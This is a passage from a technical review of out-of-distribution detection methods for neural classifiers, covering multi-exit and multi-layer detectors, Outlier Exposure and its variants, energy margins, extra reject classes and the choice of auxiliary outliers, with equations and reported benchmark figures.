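The exits share layers, so their mistakes overlap and the real share of normal inputs flagged should be lower. But to keep the total at 5%, five independent tests could each flag only about 1% of normal inputs, and such lenient thresholds let more OOD inputs through. Stopping at the first exit that flags an input also saves no computation on normal inputs, because the classifier accepts an input only after it has passed every exit.

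### Whether file size indicates the right depth

The method assumes that simple pictures are easiest to detect at early exits and complex ones at late exits. Lin and colleagues report a direct relationship between complexity and the best exit, but their detailed results don't show the same pattern. For each OOD set, the table lists the single exit with the highest AUROC, that AUROC in brackets, and the AUROC of multi-level MOOD.

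| OOD set | Average file size (bytes) | CIFAR-10: best exit | CIFAR-10: MOOD | CIFAR-100: best exit | CIFAR-100: MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 456 | 5 (99.03%) | 99.79% | 3 (95.89%) | 91.34% |
| K-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 799 | 4 (98.68%) | 99.86% | 4 (95.58%) | 97.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 917 | 4 (99.30%) | 99.91% | 4 (98.27%) | 99.11% |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 1,498 | 3 (98.78%) | 99.23% | 2 (96.13%) | 96.83% |
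| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,736 | 4 (94.97%) | 96.49% | 3 (83.64%) | 85.88% |
| Textures | 2,165 | 3 (87.32%) | 83.32% | 5 (72.66%) | 71.69% |
| STL10 (objects) | 2,222 | 3 (67.57%) | 61.31% | 5 (77.44%) | 77.58% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,255 | 3 (91.28%) | 86.74% | 4 (76.56%) | 75.67% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 2,690 | 2 (96.12%) | 92.96% | 4 (80.68%) | 77.84% |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 2,695 | 2 (96.12%) | 93.25% | 3 (80.92%) | 77.60% |

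Exit 1 is never the best. For CIFAR-10, the relationship is the opposite of the expected one, since the simplest set is easiest to detect at exit 5 and the two most complex sets at exit 2. For CIFAR-100, the expected relationship is weak at most, and the simplest and most complex sets have the same best exit.

Yet multi-level MOOD beats every individual exit on the five simplest out-of-distribution sets for CIFAR-10. Choosing a good exit can't fully explain this, because MNIST digits go mostly to exit 1, which alone reaches an AUROC of only 97.44%, while the method reaches 99.79%. The method probably does better because it compares the digits' scores at exit 1 with the scores that most CIFAR-10 photographs receive at deeper exits. If so, file size helps separate the two groups by determining which exit each image goes to. Rejecting very small files would probably catch most of the digits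 without any network.

This effect can also make detection worse. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the method misses 57.7% of MNIST digits, compared with 31.0% at the last exit. The method saves the most computation on the simplest images, which in this case are also where its accuracy drops most.

File size helps least with near OOD inputs. CIFAR-100 pictures average 2,247 bytes, 1% less than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the formula sends both to mostly the same exits. Photos of a pickup truck and a delivery van on similar roads compress to similar sizes, whether or not "pickup truck" is one of the classes. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, multi-level MOOD has an AUROC of only 84% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87% for JEM, a classifier that also learns to model the images themselves.

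### Early and late layers in other networks

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) supports the original idea better. It attached detectors to the layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The first seven detectors caught most of the OOD pictures from three simpler sets, while the last two caught most of those from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The early detectors responded more to colours and textures, and the late ones more to objects and scenes.

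*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) found that features from early layers hardly separated ImageNet training photographs from four OOD sets of plants, scenes and textures, and that clear differences appeared only in the last block. Part of the evidence is two-dimensional plots of the features, which can hide differences in other directions. But the result makes sense, because photographs of new things share most of their colours and edges with photographs of familiar things, unlike images of digits or clothes on black backgrounds.

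Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the best detection a single hidden layer could give. They computed an energy score from each layer's activations and used the test answers to pick the best hidden layer. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with energy from the logits, this raised the average AUROC from 87.58% to 90.25% on near sets and from 91.21% to 96.00% on far sets.

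Guglielmo and Masana repeated the comparison with three kinds of network and four training sets. The best hidden layer beat the logits in ten of twelve far-OOD comparisons but only six of twelve near-OOD ones. Some of the near-OOD losses were large. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer reached 79.38% and the logits 90.91%. The test favors the hidden layers, because they reversed the score at layers where OOD pictures had the more familiar-looking energy. Anyone using a real detector would have to choose both the layer and the direction of the score beforehand.

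Hidden layers were also very good at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. For Gaussian noise, the best layer had an AUROC of 99.65%, compared with 84.39% for the logits. A detector that uses such a layer may reject pictures that the classifier could have classified correctly, so its usefulness depends on the purpose.

### Combining several layers

If no single layer is reliable, a detector can combine several, but the simplest ways of doing so have not worked well. Guglielmo and Masana collected the energies of all layers into one vector and measured its distance from the vectors of training pictures. With nearest neighbours, the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 85.09% on near sets and 88.98% on far sets, both lower than with the logits alone. With a Mahalanobis distance, the detector improved on house numbers and textures but fell from 89.25% to 63.73% on Places365. The older ensemble of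 Mahalanobis distances from several layers did even worse, with 60.43% on near sets.

In *Efficient out-of-distribution detection via layer-adaptive scoring and early stopping*, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2024) fit a separate detector at each layer, a one-class support vector machine that learns a boundary around the features of familiar inputs. Their method, ES-OOD, uses the highest anomaly score from any layer and stops early when the evidence is strong. Taking the maximum has the same weakness as stopping at the first alarm, because every added layer is another chance to flag a normal input. ES-OOD therefore takes a vote among detectors before it stops. They report efficiency gains of up to 99.1%, but a normal input triggers no alarm and still goes through the whole network.

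In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) found that ES-OOD's performance varied a lot between CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its average AUROC over five OOD sets was 92.66% on a ResNet-18 but 81.68% on a DenseNet-100, where the maximum-softmax baseline reached 91.86%.

Prototype Fusion itself averages over layers instead of taking the maximum. At each of the last three stages of the network, it scales the feature vector to length one and finds the class centre at the smallest angle to it. The score is the average of the three cosine similarities. On the same ResNet-18, the average AUROC was 95.00%, against 90.75% for maximum softmax. The advantage again came from far inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, Prototype Fusion reached 87.94%, slightly below maximum softmax at 88.76%. When the training and OOD sets were swapped, on the DenseNet, it reached 67.57%, below maximum softmax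 at 75.72%.

Prototype Fusion's lead on ImageNet needs more caution, because an improvement over such weak baselines is little evidence of a good detector. Gul and colleagues report an average AUROC of 50.30% for the energy score on a ResNet-50, which is chance level. Guglielmo and Masana report 89.47% for energy on a ResNet-50, over a partly different group of far sets.

Which layers to combine depends on the network. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of pretrained image network and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped these networks unevenly. CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and can use class names as their classes, gained the most, while transformers trained on class labels hardly changed. CLIP's layers differ more from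 one another but still tend to predict the same class, so their scores add information without conflicting. The best combinations also changed from one dataset to another.

Meza De la Jara and colleagues choose layers without OOD data by scoring a batch of familiar pictures with each combination of layers and picking the one whose scores are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. On ImageNet with a CLIP model (ViT-B/16), this cut the average miss rate from 42.27% to 30.70%. The miss rate fell from 57.34% to 25.51% on textures but rose from 37.41% to 45.58% on SUN scenes. Concentration is an imperfect criterion, because a score that was the same for every picture would be perfectly concentrated but useless for detection.

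All these methods score each layer separately, so they can miss inputs whose features look normal at each layer but not in combination. For example, two features from different layers might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 within a class. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally unusual at each layer, and adding the two squared distances gives 8 for both. But the squared Mahalanobis distance in the joint space is about 4 for the first point and 80 for the second, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

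*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) uses this joint distance. It scales each layer's features to length one, joins the last layer's features to those of one earlier layer and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. The earlier layer is the one where the spread of the features narrows most sharply. Joining layers makes the covariance matrix larger and harder to estimate, so the method blends it with a simple diagonal matrix, a standard technique called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

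On a vision transformer with ImageNet as the training set, MM++ had an average AUROC of 92.18%, compared with 89.82% for the same kind of distance at the last layer alone. X-Mahalanobis, which adds up distances from many layers and also fine-tunes the classifier, reached 94.30%. As layers were added to MM++, its performance rose with the second, fell with the third and then rose again.

Careful estimation may matter as much as the extra layer. In an ablation with corrupted ImageNet pictures as the OOD set, the last layer alone reached 74.86%. Joining a second layer without shrinkage gave 76.09%, and adding shrinkage gave 84.35%. The training set was ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few pictures. With this training set, MM++ had the best average AUROC, 83.91% compared with 83.46% for X-Mahalanobis, but much of its lead came from corrupted, restyled or newly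 photographed pictures of known classes. On NINCO, a set of pictures of new classes, X-Mahalanobis scored 94.98% and MM++ scored 91.34%.

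## Training the classifier on example outliers with Outlier Exposure

Almost all the detectors described so far learn only from familiar inputs, so their low scores for unfamiliar pictures are a side effect of ordinary training. Outlier Exposure trains for low scores directly, by teaching the classifier to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers, which are example inputs from outside its training distribution. The training outliers must be separate from the test outliers, because a classifier in use will receive kinds of input that nobody collected in advance.

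### The loss and one training step

For a classifier with $K$ classes, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled pictures, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output on an outlier, which is smallest when the network gives every class a probability of $1/K$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

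Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, followed the original training schedule with these batch sizes. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 labelled pictures and 256 outliers.
2. Run all 384 through the network to get their logits.
3. Average the first loss over the labelled pictures and the second over the outliers, then add the two averages, with the second multiplied by $\lambda$.
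4. Compute how the total depends on each weight in the network, and shift all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Because each loss is an average, having twice as many outliers does not double their influence.

The gradient shows what the outliers do to the logits. Substituting the softmax formula into the outlier loss gives

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \frac{1}{K}$$

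The earlier house number, used as an outlier, has a truck logit of 3, nine other logits of 0 and a truck probability of 69%. Before multiplication by $\lambda$, the gradient is 0.59 for truck and about −0.07 for each other class, so the step lowers the truck logit and raises the rest. The gradient reaches zero when every class has a probability of 10%. The loss is then $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, down from 3.07 at the start.

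For a labelled picture, the gradient is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for the others. Outlier Exposure thus treats an outlier as a picture whose label is one tenth of each class.

### The ideal output

Suppose that pictures like $x$ occur with density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ among familiar inputs and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ among the training outliers, and that $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a familiar picture like $x$ belongs to class $y$. If the network assigns it the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$, its contribution to the expected loss is

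$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\Big]\log q_y$$

The brackets contain fixed weights, and a sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights. Dividing each weight by their total gives the ideal output:

$$q_y^* = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

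Bitterwolf and colleagues proved the same result in terms of the probability that an input is familiar.

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, a picture that could belong to only one known class gets a probability of $(1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70$ for that class where familiar inputs and outliers are equally dense. This probability falls to $(1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25$ where outliers are ten times denser. Where only outliers occur, every class gets 0.10. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling the density of outliers.

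The largest of these probabilities is the familiarity score, but it also falls when a familiar picture is ambiguous. A blurred animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog gets 0.5 for each, even if no outlier resembles it. A clear truck gets 0.70 where outliers are as common as familiar inputs, and drops to 0.5 only where outliers are 2.5 times as common. The score therefore mixes doubt about the class with novelty, as the maximum-softmax baseline does without outlier training.

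Bitterwolf and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that names the issuing country of one-euro coins. One side of the coin differs by country, while the other is the same everywhere. A photograph of the common side gives no information about the country, so the ideal classifier spreads its probability evenly across the countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, it does the same for them, so it can't tell the common side of a familiar coin from a poker chip, although the two look quite different.

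The formula also doesn't cover inputs outside both training sets. The network's output on those inputs depends on how it generalises from the outliers, so the choice of outliers matters. Only experiments can show whether the training carries over to new kinds of input.

### Settings and original results

In their main experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They trained most image classifiers with outliers for 10 epochs (passes through the familiar training set) and text classifiers for 2. To choose $\lambda$ without using the test outliers, they made validation outliers by damaging familiar pictures, for example by inverting the colours or shuffling pieces of the image.

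For CIFAR, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, after removing the CIFAR pictures it contained. The collection's creators later withdrew it because of offensive content, and the code page by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich now offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures instead. For text classifiers, the researchers used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers.

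The table gives the average AUROC over each classifier's OOD test sets, with the maximum softmax probability as the score before and after fine-tuning.

| Training set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
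| TREC (types of question) | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (positive and negative film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Outlier Exposure greatly improves detection, even of inputs unlike the training outliers. Using ordinary photographs as training outliers raised a house-number classifier's AUROC for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

But the averages combine very different tests. For CIFAR-100, the average gain was about 22 points on the three test sets of computer-generated noise or blobs, and about 10 points on the five sets of real pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, AUROC barely changed, from 75.4% to 75.7%. AUROC also rose little for the Places365 classifier on scenes from 69 categories outside its list, from 61.5% to 63.1%.

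Because training pushes all the probabilities on an outlier towards $1/K$, a detection score can use all of them instead of only the largest. Hendrycks and colleagues tried the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, the same quantity as in the outlier loss, and treated inputs with high values as familiar. With the threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, this score cut the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged from 13.99% to 7.45% for Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes, the share fell only from 9.50% to 9.04%.

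### Energy margins

The gradients of the outlier loss sum to zero across the classes, so the loss doesn't directly control the average logit. If an outlier's ten logits are all 8, the classifier already gives every class equal probability, yet the energy score is 10.3, which may be as high as that of a familiar picture. A detector that uses the energy score needs training that also lowers the average logit on outliers.

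Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the uniform target with two margins. In terms of the energy score $S$, their penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[\max(0,\, a - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - b)^2\big], \qquad a > b$$

Liu and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight and add it to the ordinary cross-entropy. With $a = 10$ and $b = 4$, a familiar picture that scores 8 incurs a penalty of 4, and an outlier that scores 7 incurs a penalty of 9. An outlier that scores 3 incurs none, so the penalty doesn't push its score any lower. They also tried a single margin between the two groups, but found training more stable with two.

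If $r$ is the probability that an input is familiar rather than an outlier, the ideal score is $S^* = ra + (1 - r)b$, which minimises $r(a - S)^2 + (1 - r)(S - b)^2$. This score moves linearly from the margin $b$ to the margin $a$ as the input becomes more familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that it doesn't depend on how the known classes divide the probability. This is because the network can add a constant to every logit without changing the softmax. In the ideal case, energy training would therefore rank the common side of a coin as fully familiar.

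### The confidence branch

A network can also have a separate output for confidence. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, attached a small branch to the last features before the logits, which returns a number $c$ between 0 and 1. During training, a low $c$ moves the prediction towards the correct answer, at a price. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out the same two-part loss, which for the correct class $y$ is

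$$-\log\big(c\,p_y + 1 - c\big) - \beta \log c$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61 with $c = 1$ and 1.20 with $c = 0.5$, so lowering $c$ reduces the loss. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.95, the same change raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.72. The branch therefore learns to return low values for inputs that the network tends to get wrong. In use, the network makes its prediction without help from the correct label, and $c$ is the familiarity score.

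This training uses no outliers, so the branch learns about mistakes on familiar inputs and only indirectly how to respond to unfamiliar ones. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, its AUROC was higher than that of maximum softmax for CIFAR-10 (86.9% compared with 84.4%) but lower for Tiny ImageNet (63.4% compared with 65.3%). They then added $0.5 \log c$ on outliers to the loss, which pushes $c$ towards zero for them. AUROC rose to 93.7% for CIFAR-10 and 90.6% for Tiny ImageNet.

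The gradient of the added term with respect to the branch's raw output, before the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1, is proportional to $1 - c$. Training therefore pushes hardest on outliers that already have low confidence and only weakly on those with confidence near 1, which are the ones a detector would miss. The standard loss for separating two groups, $-\log(1 - c)$ on outliers, pushes hardest on the high-confidence outliers instead. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report a comparison of the two, so the branch may have had room for improvement.

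### An extra class for outliers

Perhaps the most obvious design adds a class for "none of these". The network gets $K + 1$ outputs, the outliers get the last label, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy. The detector can then score how familiar an input is as one minus the probability of the extra class, or as the largest probability among the known classes.

These two scores behave differently in the ideal case. The table compares them with the other methods for ten classes, using $\lambda = 0.5$ for Outlier Exposure and energy margins of 10 and 4. The last three columns give equal weight to familiar inputs and outliers.

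| Input | Outlier Exposure, largest probability | Energy | One minus extra class | Largest known class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear class | 1.00 | 10 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Familiar, two equally likely classes | 0.50 | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Familiar, all ten classes equally likely | 0.10 | 10 or more | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| One clear class, outliers equally dense | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
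| One clear class, outliers ten times denser | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Outliers only | 0.10 | 4 or less | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The third row is the coin and the last is the poker chip. Outlier Exposure gives both 0.10, while the other scores separate them. The largest known probability separates them only narrowly, because it also reflects doubt about the class.

Published results for the extra class conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive even when trained with outliers, but gave no figures. Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*. Their extra-class classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, reached an AUROC of 97.67% on LSUN scenes, compared with 83.4% for Outlier Exposure, and 93.98% on Places365, compared with 86.5%. It did slightly worse than Outlier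 Exposure on house numbers (85.44% against 86.9%) and worse on random noise (90.03% against 95.7%), though its noise results varied widely between runs.

Thulasidasan and colleagues copied the published Outlier Exposure results rather than training those classifiers themselves. The published networks were fine-tuned with outliers for only ten epochs, whereas Thulasidasan's networks trained on familiar pictures combined with 100,000 outliers. Longer exposure to outliers could account for part of the difference in results. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from the start, it wrongly flagged 6.15% of familiar pictures at the threshold that caught 95% of outliers, compared with 9.50% after fine-tuning.

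The four test sets in the image comparison were also all far from the training classes. In the text comparison, Thulasidasan and colleagues listed Outlier Exposure's false-flag rates under FPR95, although the original paper measured them with only 90% of OOD inputs caught, which makes Outlier Exposure look better than it should. Even so, the results varied widely between OOD sets. The film-review classifier flagged 0.06% of familiar reviews with the extra class and 11.3% with Outlier Exposure when the OOD set was Yelp reviews, but 70.9% and 33.0% when it was image descriptions.

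Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the main methods with the same network, schedule and outliers, which came from the OpenImages photograph collection. The exception was the energy model, which they fine-tuned for only ten epochs. As before, the threshold keeps 95% of familiar inputs.

| Training and score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: average miss rate | CIFAR-10: miss rate on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: average miss rate |
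|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum softmax | 95.16% | 53.01% | 60.43% | 77.16% | 67.57% |
| Outlier Exposure, maximum softmax | 95.06% | 15.20% | 54.05% | 77.19% | 35.03% |
| Energy margins, energy | 94.13% | 18.59% | 65.60% | 73.47% | 35.91% |
| Extra class, one minus its probability | 95.21% | 18.83% | 72.00% | 77.61% | 31.14% |
| Extra class, largest known probability | 95.21% | 16.52% | 55.16% | 77.61% | 33.32% |

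Averaged over five combinations of training set and outliers, the methods had almost equal miss rates of 19.53% for Outlier Exposure and 19.29% and 19.58% for the two extra-class scores. The kind of OOD input made more difference. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the probability of the extra class missed only 11.58% of house numbers, compared with 47.36% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it missed 72.00% of CIFAR-100 pictures, more than a classifier trained without outliers did.

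This pattern makes sense because the extra class learns what separates the training outliers from the known classes, and a new kind of animal may have more in common with the known animals than with most outliers. Doubt about which known class fits is then useful evidence that the input is OOD, though not in the coin example. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the largest known-class probability as the safest score when the OOD inputs are unknown. They also got good results from a classifier with a separate familiar-or-outlier output, as long as both tasks shared one network. With CIFAR-10, that output's average miss rate was 19.56%, compared with 23.49% for a separate network trained only to tell familiar inputs from outliers.

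*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar near-tie on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. For CIFAR-10, the recent extra-class method OCL had an AUROC of 94.84% on near inputs and 96.71% on far ones, compared with 94.82% and 96.00% for Outlier Exposure.

Outlier Exposure keeps the same outputs and can continue training an existing classifier. By contrast, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, reports that adding a class to a fine-tuned model disrupts its learned features, so the researchers restarted from a general ImageNet network.

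### The effect on class accuracy

In the ideal case, Outlier Exposure doesn't change the predicted class. The formula adds the same amount to every class before dividing by a common total, so the most probable class remains the most probable. Any loss of accuracy must come from limited data, limited training or a network that can't fit both goals at once.

Outlier Exposure can slightly raise or lower a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test pictures. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hendrycks and colleagues had an error rate of 5.16% before fine-tuning with outliers and 5.27% after it, but 4.26% when it trained with outliers from the start. Wan and colleagues report that accuracy fell slightly on all three of their training sets, from 95.06% to 94.63% for CIFAR-10, from 77.25% to 76.84% for CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 85.78% for ImageNet-200.

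Accuracy on altered pictures of known classes is a bigger concern. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outliers from other ImageNet classes. Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of known classes from a shifted distribution, possibly because altered pictures share some features with the outliers. Training to flatten the output on outliers would then also weaken the evidence for the correct class. A user who checks accuracy only on clean test pictures would not notice this drop.

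### Replacing the uniform target

Several revisions keep the outliers but change the target. MixOE blends a familiar picture with an outlier and blends their targets in the same proportion. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% outlier would have a target of 73% for cat and 3% for each of the other nine classes. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on this idea by mixing logits. Blending pictures alone does not clearly improve detection. In tests by Wan and colleagues, MixOE had an AUROC of 88.73% on near inputs for CIFAR-10, compared with 94.82% for plain Outlier Exposure.

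Wan and colleagues object that the uniform target treats all classes alike, even though an outlier such as a school bus resembles a truck more than a cat. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), instead uses a softened copy of the network's own prediction as the target. It computes this copy by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. For the house number with a truck logit of 3, a temperature of 3 gives a target of 23% for truck and 8.5% for each other class. If the target stays fixed during the step, the gradient on the truck logit is 0.46, compared with 0.59 with the uniform target. A further loss term pulls the softened prediction towards the uniform distribution, and training adjusts $T$ between 1 and 10.

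The new target doesn't change the ideal output for an input that occurs only among outliers. That output is still an even split, because both outlier terms in the loss are smallest when all the logits are equal. The milder push can matter while training is incomplete, or where outliers overlap with familiar inputs. Wan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but an upper bound doesn't determine how large the gap will be, so the case for AOE rests on its results.

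The gains were uneven. Training the network and the temperature together raised CIFAR-100 AUROC on far inputs from 81.41% to 86.04%, but AUROC on near inputs barely changed (88.30% to 88.32%). For CIFAR-10, AUROC improved by about one point on both near and far inputs. For ImageNet-200, AUROC on far inputs rose from 88.21% to 89.24%, still below the 90.13% of a classifier trained without outliers. Accuracy was slightly higher than with plain Outlier Exposure on all three training sets.

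An ablation also casts some doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues tested random soft targets, which presumably contain no information about which classes an outlier resembles. Scores on CIFAR-100 were 88.36% for near inputs and 84.11% for far ones, which is more than half of the far-input gain. A fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 85.48% on far inputs, within the variation between runs of the 86.04% for the learned temperature. Much of the benefit for CIFAR-100 may come from using a less rigid target, whether or not the target reflects resemblances such as that between a school bus and a truck.

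## Choosing the outliers to train on

The choice of auxiliary outliers can matter more than the choice of loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no difference between Outlier Exposure and an extra class when they used the same outliers for both. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) kept the training method for a CIFAR-100 classifier the same but switched the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images to a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The average miss rate fell from 32.30% to 15.49%.

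### Size and variety

Hendrycks and colleagues report the results of their experiments on outlier sets as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes.

Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a threshold catches 90% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones, then with 100 OOD and 500 familiar inputs it flags 90 OOD inputs and 50 familiar ones, so precision is 64%. If there are 10,000 familiar inputs instead of 500, it wrongly flags 1,000 and precision drops to 8%. Hendrycks and colleagues test with one OOD input for every five familiar ones, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

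"Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from some of the CIFAR-100 classes. The average AUPR was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. In the paper's main CIFAR-10 experiment, AUPR was 59.2% without training outliers and 90.5% with outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset.

CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class, so the number of outliers probably increased with their variety. Two other results suggest that variety matters more. A sample of 50,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger sample used in the main experiments, which was about 1% of the collection. The CIFAR-10 training set also has 50,000 pictures but only ten classes, and using it as the outlier set hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier.

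Training on more random outliers from the same pool improves detection little. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) tripled the number of outliers used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. The average miss rate fell only from 19.25% to 19.19%, while training time rose from 5.0 to 8.9 hours.

### Realism, closeness and unintended cues

Hendrycks and colleagues tried the simple method of adding noise to the training pictures to make outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before. Real outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers, however, as the house-number classifier's better detection of emojis showed. Their exact source may not matter much either. A film-review classifier did about as well with outliers from Project Gutenberg books as with outliers from Wikipedia (an AUROC of 90.1% versus 89.3%).

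It matters more that the outliers resemble the familiar inputs in everything except content. Otherwise the network can separate the two groups by an unintended cue. Suppose all the familiar pictures are PNG files, while all the outliers were once JPEG files, whose compression leaves faint square blocks. The network can minimise the outlier loss by giving every class equal probability whenever it finds blocks, without learning anything about unfamiliar objects. The training then doesn't help it detect OOD pictures without blocks, and it may give a low score to a familiar picture that someone saves as a JPEG. Resolution can also be a cue if the outliers are shrunken large photographs and the familiar pictures are not. In text, the cue may be spacing, capital letters or sentence length.

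Hendrycks and colleagues found this problem in their text experiments. Processing the outlier text to look more like the familiar text improved detection significantly. A user can check for such cues in three ways:

- **Swap the formats.** Process familiar test inputs the way the outliers were processed, and the reverse. If the scores follow the format, the network has learned the cue.
- **Hide the content.** Train a small classifier to separate familiar inputs from outliers using only tiny patches of each picture, or only the punctuation and length of each text. High accuracy shows that a cue is available, though not that the main network uses it.
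- **Hold out a known class.** Train without one of the classes and use its examples as OOD inputs. They come from the same source as the familiar inputs, so format can't give them away.

### Selecting hard outliers

In a large, varied pool, most outliers may be so easy that they teach the network little after the first few passes. Chen and colleagues therefore choose new outliers before each epoch, using a classifier with an extra class:

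1. Draw 400,000 random pictures from the pool.
2. Compute the current network's probability of the extra class for each one.
3. Sort the pictures from lowest to highest, so that those the network finds most familiar come first.
4. Skip a fraction $q$ of the list, and train on the next 100,000.

The method has to skip the hardest "outliers" because they may be pictures of known classes that are in the pool by mistake. With $q = 0.125$, it skips the first 50,000 pictures. The table gives average miss rates on six sets of unaltered OOD pictures, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool.

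| Fraction skipped | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 5.35% | 38.56% |

Training the same way on randomly chosen outliers gave 2.65% and 51.50%. For CIFAR-100, every choice of $q$ beat random selection, but Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 based on the validation outliers, and 0.125 would have worked better on the test sets. With the ImageNet pool, which contains far fewer near-duplicates of CIFAR images, skipping no outliers worked best.

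Ming and colleagues object that this selection is greedy because it relies on a single estimate of where the boundary lies, which may be wrong early in training. Their method, POEM, keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries. It fits a linear function $w^\top h$ of the network's features $h$, with a target of 3 for outliers and −3 for familiar pictures. Before each epoch, it draws one $w$ from this distribution and selects the 50,000 of 400,000 outliers for which $w^\top h$ is closest to zero.

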